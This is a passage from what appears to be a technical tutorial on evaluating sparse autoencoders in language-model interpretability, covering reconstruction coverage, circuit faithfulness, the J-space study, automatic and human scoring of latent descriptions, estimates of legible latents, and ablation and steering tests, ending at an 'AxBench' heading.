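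The L0 on the graph is an average, and designs with the same average can distribute their latents differently across tokens. A TopK SAE uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably wasteful, since some tokens presumably need more than others. L0 also counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Dead latents make dictionary sizes hard to compare too, because two dictionaries with the same nominal size can have very different numbers of working latents. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE.

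A better position on the frontier does not guarantee a better dictionary. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, SAEs explained much of the variance without finding the right directions. Gao and colleagues also found that the best L0 depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, raising L0 made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns, but it also made individual latents better at detecting known properties such as sentiment and gave each latent a more concentrated effect on the model's output. These improvements reversed at an L0 of 512, which is close to the layer's 768 entries.

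### The unexplained remainder

The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be noise that needs no explanation, or structure that the method missed. Evidence suggests that at least some of it is structure, but nobody has established how much.

Part of the error comes from features too rare for a dictionary of a given size to capture. The first term of the formula describes this part, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. Another part comes from giving the right latents the wrong values. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping a trained SAE's directions and its choice of active latents fixed, then searching for the values that minimised the error. Reconstruction improved noticeably for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, so some of the error came from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

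The error that remains in the limit is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect any, but their curves fitted the data much better when they allowed for it. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise that is very hard to compress, or other kinds of structure. The circle formed by the days of the week is one example of such structure. The limit in the table rises slightly with $k$, but this doesn't distinguish structure from noise, because extra active latents can capture more structure and also fit more noise.

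The effect on the model's predictions is more informative. Leaving the remainder out of GPT-4 did as much harm as removing 90% of the training compute, so the remainder isn't just noise that later layers ignore. However, a small part of it could be responsible for most of the damage, and some of the damage might come from errors the reconstruction introduces rather than information it omits.

Coverage falls further if one counts only what people can describe. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues automatically generated an explanation for every latent, using short token patterns with wildcards. They then replaced each latent's real value with the one its explanation predicted and ran the model. At best, it predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token, but it lost most of what the SAE's reconstruction had preserved. Such patterns can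 express only very simple ideas, so better descriptions would presumably preserve more.

### Coverage of a single behaviour

Many researchers want to explain one behaviour instead of a whole layer. They look for a circuit, a set of components (such as neurons or latents) that together produce the behaviour. To measure how much of it a circuit $C$ accounts for, they leave the circuit running, ablate everything else, and calculate its faithfulness:

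$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers the correct form of a verb. $m(M)$ is its value for the whole model, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit runs normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when the researcher ablates every component. The formula is the same as for loss recovered, but applied to one behaviour. The size of the circuit plays the role of L0, and it matters because the whole model would count as a perfectly faithful circuit but be useless as an explanation.

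A circuit can be faithful without being complete. To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the model still shows 60% of the behaviour, other components can also produce much of it, even if the circuit's faithfulness is 90%.

Faithfulness is as sensitive to the ablation method as loss recovered is. Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 units above the incorrect one. When a researcher holds everything outside the circuit at its average value, the difference is 3.6. With every component at its average the difference is 0, so faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 90\%$. She then tries a harsher ablation, giving each ablated component the value it had in a sentence that requires the other verb. The difference is 2 when she replaces only the components outside the circuit and $-4$ when she replaces them all, so faithfulness is $(2 + 4)/(4 +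 4) = 75\%$.

Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to explain the choice between singular and plural. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, so the circuit has to account for more. Arora and colleagues used averages in their study of verbs, so their result applies to the narrower question of singular or plural.

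Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how a model produces one output from a prompt. The nodes of a graph are the input tokens, the active latents of a transcoder, the output, and "error nodes" that represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through latents back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score (which is unrelated to a circuit's completeness) is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

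Suppose an output gets 70% of its input from latents and 30% from error nodes, and those latents get 80% of theirs from input tokens and 20% from error nodes. The replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8)/(1 + 0.7)$, or about 74%. It is higher because it counts all input from latents as explained, even when those latents get some of their own input from error nodes.

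Neither score uses an ablation, so researchers don't have to choose a reference value. But both scores are calculated from the graph's estimates of influence, so a high score means that the graph contains few errors according to those estimates. Researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether it works the way the graph represents it.

### The J-space study

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that variance can be a very poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later in the text. At each layer $\ell$ they calculated how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ would alter the final layer's activation at the same or a later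 token $t'$, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The "J-space" consists of every activation that is a sum of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight.

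The limit of 25 is essential because there are more J-lens directions than entries in the activation, so without a limit they might be able to rebuild any activation perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues chose the limit by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25. They then measured how much more variance these directions explained than the same number of random ones, and the difference was never more than 10%.

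They also measured the J-space share of vectors that represent particular concepts, which they had found without using the J-lens:

| What they decomposed | J-lens directions allowed | Share of variance in the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activations in the middle layers | About 25 | At most 10%, beyond random directions |
| Vectors for concepts named in a prompt | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
| Vectors for unspoken steps in reasoning | 25 | Roughly 10–15% |

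To test whether the model uses this small part, they gave it questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

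In a further experiment, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept in each of 90 questions by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this vector into its J-space part and the remainder, which held most of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had depended on the J-space too.

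They got a similar result when they asked the model to name something it was thinking of (the source of the 59% and 5% that Shi and colleagues cite). They rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping them, so the comparison shows that the J-space part has more effect than the other part at equal size, but not how much each contributes at its natural size.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

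The 90% of the variance outside the J-space still matters for other things. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### Why so little variance can matter so much

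Ostrow and colleagues explain this mathematically. They show that the J-lens favours directions along which a small change has a large effect on later layers, and a similar effect across tokens and contexts. These properties don't depend on how much the activations vary along the direction, and they prove that the selected directions can hold an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two independent coordinates, that coordinate plays the same role whether it holds 1% or 99% of the variance.

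Gurnee and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. A component can therefore be small at the layer where researchers measure it but have a large effect soon afterwards.

"A few percent of variance" also sounds smaller than it is. Variance is a squared quantity, so a component with 10% of the variance has about a third of the typical length of the whole vector. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity, a looser description than the measurement supports. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, explains that the figure is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information.

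The J-lens probably also misses some of the concepts it is meant to find, because each direction corresponds to a single token and many concepts have no single-token name. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda calls the method a useful but noisy approximation to the model's working memory. If he is right, the real working memory could account for more than 10% of the variance.

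Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, nevertheless found the causal evidence persuasive. He considered a simpler explanation, that the vectors for an intermediate concept and its answer (such as France and Paris) overlap, so swapping one partly swaps the other. If so, both swaps should work at the same layers, but in Anthropic's data, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda's reproduction on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, was less clear-cut, because the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

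Other results are mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would carry over to many kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the J-lens did worse than an older, simpler method. But its author fitted the lens on at most 150 passages, compared with about 1,000 in the original study, and GPT-2 is a far weaker model. The replication is evidence about how widely the method works, but it did not test the claim about variance.

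An SAE that rebuilt everything except the J-space could explain around 90% of the variance and still omit what the model needs for multi-step reasoning. Loss recovered might also miss this problem, because removing the J-space disturbed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on multi-step questions. An average over ordinary text would include few of the tokens where the damage was serious. A researcher who wants to explain multi-step reasoning should therefore run the model on the SAE's reconstructions and check how many multi-step questions it still answers correctly.

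## Rating and counting legible features

Legibility is a property of individual latents, whereas coverage is a property of the whole dictionary, so researchers usually report the number or share of latents that are legible. Tens of thousands of latents are too many to read through, so the count normally comes from a sample.

### From a sample to a count

A researcher draws a random sample of live latents and collects passages on which each one is active. A person or a language model (the explainer) reads some of these passages and writes a description of the latent. Another person or model (the judge) scores the description on passages the explainer did not read. The researcher applies a cutoff to the scores and multiplies the share of latents that pass by the number of live latents in the dictionary.

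In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated both describing latents and testing the descriptions. In their main experiments, they ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, described each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. The judge then used the description to predict which of 200 passages activated the latent, as half of them did. Describing a million latents would cost about $200.

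The choice of text and the length of the passages affect the count before anyone has rated a latent. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, 15% were never active on this text, but only 1% were never active on text closer to the SAE's training data. Two researchers could therefore start from quite different numbers of live latents in the same dictionary. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to reveal a latent that tracks something over several pages.

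### Earlier counts

The practice began with image networks. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues used images in which people had outlined objects, materials and other concepts. For each unit of a network, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values, and compared these regions with the outlines of each concept. The score was the shared area divided by the combined area. A unit counted as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04.

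A cutoff of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,600, and they share 100. The combined area is 2,500, so the score is 0.04, even though 90% of the unit's regions lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also counted how many distinct concepts had a detector, so twenty dog detectors would count as one concept.

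*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) extended the counting of legible features to language models. GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron in a version of GPT-2 and then scored its own descriptions. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to describe many interesting ones well.

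A score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activated it most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the descriptions of the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons were far from faithful as predictions of when those neurons would be active. So the 1,000 neurons counted are those whose strongest activations GPT-4 could describe, which is a weaker property than legibility.

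In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had one of their own researchers score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. His 14-point rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the activations fitted it, whether the unit's effects on the next token made sense, and how specific the explanation was. The latents scored much higher than the neurons. The researchers considered latents with more than 8 points quite interpretable, but called this judgement very subjective. Blinding makes the comparison with neurons fair, because the rater can't favour the latents. It does less to make a count of interpretable latents reliable, since a generous rater would pass more latents and neurons alike.

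### Simulation and detection

There are two main ways to turn a description into an automatic score (an autointerp score). In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent is active on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

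Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 4, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. The judge finds the strongest activation, misses the other one and predicts one that isn't there, which gives a correlation of 0.71. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so the judge only needs to get the pattern right, not the absolute values.

In detection, the judge reads the description and a whole passage, then answers yes or no: is the latent active anywhere in the passage? If it answers yes for 70 of 100 passages that activate the latent and for 10 of 100 that don't, its accuracy is $(70 + 90)/200 = 80\%$, compared with about 50% for guessing. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test suits SAEs because a latent is zero on almost all text, so most of its variance comes from whether it is active at all.

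Detection is also far cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents at $588 for detection and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. They also introduced fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

These designs can give the same description very different scores. One latent responded to web addresses containing query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the judge only had to distinguish highlighted links from other highlighted text, but 0.19 on simulation, where it had to identify which parts of the address were active. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the verbs when they were highlighted,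 but they are so common that the description did little to help predict which passages would activate the latent. Over 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44. Two papers that report a share of "interpretable" latents may therefore be measuring different things.

### What moves the score

A test with equal numbers of active passages and inactive ones, or negatives, is very unlike ordinary text, because most latents in the study by Paulo and colleagues were active on less than 0.1% of the text. The judge that marked 70% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones as active gives a detection score of 80% on such a test. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, a latent with a frequency of 0.1% is active on 100. The judge would mark 70 of those as active, along with 9,990 of the others. The latent is therefore active on fewer than 1% of the passages the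 judge marks as active.

Random negatives also tend to be too easy. For example, a latent might be active on the word "apple" when it refers to the fruit but not the company. Very few random passages contain the word, so the description "the word apple" would score as well as the correct one. A harder test uses passages that activate a similar latent as negatives. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of descriptions can't distinguish a latent from similar ones.

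*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that only five of 18 ways to score a description passed its sanity tests. Correlation and the overlap score from *Network Dissection* both passed. Researchers usually choose passages for simulation by mixing the strongest activations with random text, but this method failed, as did tests that use only strongly activating inputs. The area under the curve (AUC), which some researchers use for detection, also failed on its own. AUC is the chance that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so it does not depend on how rare the active passages are.

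The range of activations matters both when the explainer writes the description and when the judge tests it. One latent's strongest activations were on the word "buffer". An explainer shown only these described the concept of a buffer, and its description scored 0.74 on detection across the whole range of activations. An explainer also shown weaker activations identified that the latent responded to "buff" and "Buffy" too, and its description scored 0.93. If the judge had tested only the strongest activations, the narrower description would have seemed accurate.

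Weak activations can also confuse the explainer. Another latent responded most strongly to passages about food, especially leftovers, and a description based on those passages scored 0.89. With passages from the whole activation range, the explainer produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. But overall the wider sample was slightly better, with a median detection score of 0.74 compared with 0.72.

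A weaker judge lowers the scores. For the same descriptions, the median detection score was 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.70 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median detection score of 0.72 but the highest median simulation score, 0.33, compared with 0.29 and 0.26 for the two Llama models. With a detection cutoff of 0.73, more than half of the latents would pass with the larger Llama model and fewer than half with either of the others.

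Even the random choice of passages can reorder the latents. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same latents while changing one part of the process at a time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

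Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance when the same latent gets a new score. An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that a latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that its score is mostly noise. They tested SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.86 and 0.93 |
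| Explainer | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.57 and 0.44 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.03 and 0.16 |
| Random choice of activating passages | 0.18 and 0.07 | about 0 in both |

Two random sets of passages produced top-ten lists of latents that overlapped about as much as expected by chance, for both detection and simulation. The effect of changing the text source is harder to interpret, because a latent for computer code may have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text.

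A low ICC can also arise because the latents are all about equally legible, which leaves few stable differences to find. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 100–267 latents per condition, and they used a single judge, so they could not measure how the choice of judge affects stability. Still, anyone who wants to pick out particular latents should score them on several sets of passages.

Averages were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But noise can bias a count of latents above a cutoff. Suppose every latent's true score is 0.75 and the cutoff is 0.80, so none should pass. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% will pass. With a cutoff of 0.70, all should pass, but the same error would make about 16% fail.

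### Human ratings

An automatic score is useful only if it agrees with human judgment. Paulo and colleagues asked human raters how well each description fitted passages on which the latent was active. The raters chose from four options: unrelated, vaguely related, present but incomplete, and a full description of the active tokens. This scale resembles the 0–3 rubric that Claude 3 Opus applied to latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. Across 81 latents and about 700 passages, the rank correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This moderate agreement is enough to separate clear descriptions from poor ones, but not to settle cases near a cutoff.

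A rater who sees only active passages can't tell whether a description also fits text on which the unit is silent. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) goes further, objecting that most human studies use only the inputs with the highest activations. It proposes having people label inputs from the whole activation range, then correlating the labels with the activations. It reports cutting the cost about 40-fold by choosing the most informative inputs and statistically combining several people's answers.

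*Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourced study of image networks, aimed to spend about $2.20 on each pair of neuron and description, with three raters and 180 inputs. Its supplement gives an expected error of 20–25% in the resulting correlation. At that price, rating a sample of 200 units with one description each would cost about $440, but judging a passage of text probably takes longer than judging an image.

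Controls help show whether raters are paying attention and whether the task makes sense. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, mixed the texts they wanted judged with real activating passages and texts written for an unrelated latent, without telling the raters which was which. The raters called 96% of the real passages closely related to the latent's other passages or indistinguishable from them, and gave none of the unrelated texts either rating.

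### Scoring without a description

A latent can fail an autointerp test because it has no clear meaning or because the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by leaving out the description. In their test, intruder detection, a judge sees five short passages. Four activate the latent at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

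The researchers took the test themselves, on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The Pearson correlation with the human results was 0.84 for intruder detection with a language model, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This comparison favours intruder detection, because the people did that task too.

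The model usually found latents less legible than the people did. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, since it suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. But the only human raters were the authors, who know SAEs well, and they saw only 10–20 sets of passages per latent on average. For a latent with a true accuracy of 65%, a score based on ten sets has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the human results for individual latents are imprecise. On a separate set of 40 latents, two human raters had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69.

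A high score obtained without a description shows that the activating passages have something in common, but not what it is. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of changing the latent still needs a label.

### Precision and recall

Specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent is active) is also called precision, and sensitivity (whether the latent is active when the concept is present) is also called recall. The French latent that was inactive on most French text, for example, had high precision but low recall. Some papers, including *Beyond Top Activations*, treat the description as a predictor of the latent rather than the latent as a predictor of the concept, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall.

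Intruder detection and human ratings of active passages mainly measure precision. Measuring recall requires finding text that contains the concept and checking whether the latent is active on it. If the concept comes from a description of the latent, low recall may mean only that the description is too broad.

Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The score is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. They tested a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

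The human raters confirmed that these failures were real. They judged 62 texts that should have activated a latent but didn't, and found 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real passages, compared with 83% for the real passages themselves. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor recall, but 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%. The true share may be higher, because they excluded rare latents and latents that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own passages.

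The test is also lenient because it measures recall for whatever the passages have in common, which may be much narrower than the label someone later gives the latent. Suppose the French latent is active only on French recipes. The model would read the recipes and write more of them, and the latent would be active on most, so the score would be high even though the latent's recall for French is very low.

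Changing the wording without changing the meaning is another way to test recall. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, took texts on which a latent was active, paraphrased them, and measured how often it remained active. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $K$, the number of latents kept for each activation. For rarer latents, which they defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, recall fell as $K$ rose:

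| Latents kept ($K$) | Rarer latents still active after a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Quadrupling the dictionary size made almost no difference. Raising $K$ made these latents less reliable but improved the reconstruction, so a researcher who tuned the SAE for coverage alone would have chosen a higher $K$.

Latents seem to disappear after a paraphrase because only the $K$ highest-scoring ones can be active. Suppose $K$ is 3 and the highest scores are 9, 7, 4.1 and 4.0. The latent with 4.1 is active, but a paraphrase that lowers its score to 3.9 removes it, even though the evidence for its concept has hardly changed. In the largest dictionary with $K = 128$, latents closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases and those farthest from it after 0.6%. ReLU also removes a latent if its score falls to zero or below, even if it is among the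 top $K$.

Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss to penalise this kind of displacement. On GPT-2, the term raised the recall of the rarer latents from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts they had not used to develop the method. On Gemma 2 9B, it made no clear difference.

They averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and gave the SAE this single vector, which is not how an SAE is normally used. They also left out latents active less than 0.5% of the time, although most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues studied were rarer than that. A latent that tracks a particular word *should* also become inactive when a paraphrase removes the word. The effect of $K$ is easier to trust than the percentages, since all the SAEs were tested the same way.

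Dictionary size may still matter over a wider range of sizes. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower average recall for seven SAE designs. Their largest dictionaries had about a million latents, compared with 12,288 in the GPT-2 experiment.

### A worked count

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents, of which 20% are dead, and 150 out of a random sample of 200 live latents pass the test. There are about 52,400 live latents and 75% of the sample passed, so the estimate is about 39,300 legible latents. The 95% range for the share is

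$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06,$$

or from 69% to 81%. That gives between about 36,200 and 42,500 legible latents.

This range covers only sampling error. A sample of 800 would halve its width. At the prices Paulo and colleagues quote, a researcher could score every live latent by detection for about $310, which would remove the sampling error but none of the other errors.

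The cutoff can move the count much further. For the Gemma dictionary with about 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74, with the middle half of the latents between 0.63 and 0.85. If the invented sample had the same spread, a cutoff of 0.63 would pass 150 latents, and higher cutoffs would give these counts:

| Cutoff | Latents that pass, out of 200 | Estimated legible latents | 95% range from sampling |
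|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 150 | 39,300 | 36,200–42,500 |
| 0.74 | 100 | 26,200 | 22,600–29,800 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 13,100 | 10,000–16,300 |

The three ranges do not overlap. The lowest cutoff is hard to defend, because when Paulo and colleagues gave latents randomly chosen descriptions, a quarter of them scored 0.58 or more. But no higher cutoff is an obvious choice. The human results of Paulo and Belrose depend just as much on the cutoff. About a third of their latents scored over 80%, while roughly six in seven scored at least 30%, so the share counted as legible could be a minority or a large majority.

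The judge's mistakes also affect the count. Suppose people check some of the results, and the automatic test turns out to pass 95% of the latents they consider legible, but also 40% of those they don't. If $\pi$ is the true share of legible latents, then $0.75 = 0.95\pi + 0.40(1 - \pi)$, so $\pi$ is about 64%. The estimate falls from 39,300 to about 33,400, which is below the original range.

The number of live latents also needs checking. When Huang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 9B, only about half were ever active in their data. With that share instead of 80%, the estimate would be about 25,300 if 75% of the sample still passed. Some of the inactive latents might become active on a larger or more varied sample of text.

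A researcher can also extrapolate only to the population she sampled. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 latents from their dictionary of a million, but only 2,061 met their conditions for testing. The 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on autointerp are 65% of the latents tested and 13% of those drawn. Multiplying 65% by a million would assume that the untested latents are as legible as the tested ones, which is doubtful because the untested ones are rarer or depend on longer passages. Of the 1,347 latents, 1,265 also have a recall above 50%.

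Even a perfectly measured count is of latents, not concepts. It gives a latent active once in a million tokens the same weight as one active in every sentence, and it rises when a larger dictionary splits one concept among several latents.

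## Testing features by intervention

Researchers count legible latents only by observing a network as it runs. To find out whether the network uses a latent, they have to change its value and see what happens to the output. Removing the latent (ablation) tests whether the model depends on it for that input. Raising its value (steering) tests whether it can change the output the way its label predicts. Replacing its value with the one it has on a different input tests whether it carries a particular piece of information, such as which country a city is in.

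### The arithmetic of an edit

All three edits use the clamping formula, $x' = x + (s - z_i)\,d_i$, and differ only in the new value $s$. In the toy dictionary from earlier, the activation was $(1.8, 2.6)$ and the French latent had the value 2.95 and the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edits give these results:

| Edit | New value of the latent | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | (−0.56, 0.83) |
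| Steering | 10 | (7.44, 6.83) |
| Swap with a mostly English token | 0.45 | (−0.20, 1.10) |

Some researchers steer by adding a fixed multiple of a latent's direction instead of setting the latent to a fixed value. The latent's final value then depends on how active it already was.

Editing the latent and passing the decoder's output to the next layer also deletes the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so the model's behaviour changes for two reasons. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 2.3 when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions, and 2.35 when the French latent is also set to zero. Compared with the normal model, the ablation seems to raise the loss by 0.35. But 0.30 of this comes from the SAE's errors, so ablating a useless latent would also seem to raise the loss by 0.30.

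*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this by keeping the error in place, as the clamping formula does. The alternative is to leave the error out of both runs and compare 2.35 with 2.30. That comparison is fair, but it tests the latent in a model that the SAE has already damaged.

Keeping the error has a drawback too, because it may contain part of the concept. In the toy example, the sparsity penalty had shrunk the French value from 3 to 2.95, so the ablated activation still contains 0.05 units of French. That is negligible, but if an SAE captured only half of a concept, the other half would remain after the ablation and the latent might look unimportant.

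### Ablation

To test whether a model needs the French latent, a researcher can set the latent to zero on French text and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. She should also check that the model still predicts English well. This check is partly guaranteed to succeed, because the latent is already zero on most English tokens and removing it there changes nothing. The English tokens on which the latent is active are more informative.

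She also needs a control for the size of the edit. Ablating the latent in the toy example removes a vector of length 2.95, and removing any vector that long might do some harm. If the loss on French text rises by 0.20 when she ablates the latent and by 0.02 when she subtracts random vectors of the same length, the latent's direction affects that loss much more than most directions do. The latent might still represent something other than the language, such as a topic common in the French passages she chose.

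When ablating a latent has no effect, the model may be relying on other latents for the same concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained simple classifiers to predict known concepts from an SAE's latents, and found that accuracy generally kept improving until the classifiers used about ten latents. Ablating one of the ten may have little effect even if the model depends heavily on the group, so it helps to ablate related latents together as well as one at a time.

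### What a steering test should report

A few striking examples, like the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, show that steering can work. A study needs more than such examples to show how often steering works and how specific its effects are.

Testing a feature by intervention requires a prediction written down before anyone sees the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". This would be a failure if the prediction had been more uses of "primary", but someone who saw the output before making a prediction could easily call it a success.

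A steering test should use a range of strengths, because the result at a single strength can be misleading. Arad and colleagues steered a latent for hair. At a low strength nothing changed, at a medium strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, and at a high strength it repeated the word "hair". The researcher should choose the best strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another, because otherwise some of the apparent effect will be due to chance.

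A steering experiment needs random directions of the same length as a control. Suppose steering with a feature's direction makes the model continue 30% of English prompts in French. If none of 100 random directions does this for more than 2% of prompts, the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the intervention. The random directions also show how much incoherence an intervention of that size causes by itself.

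An intervention test needs to measure fluency and unrelated behaviour, because a model that answers every question with "hair hair hair" would pass a test that only checks whether it mentions hair. The latents tested should be a random sample, unlike those in the clamping tests on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### AxBench

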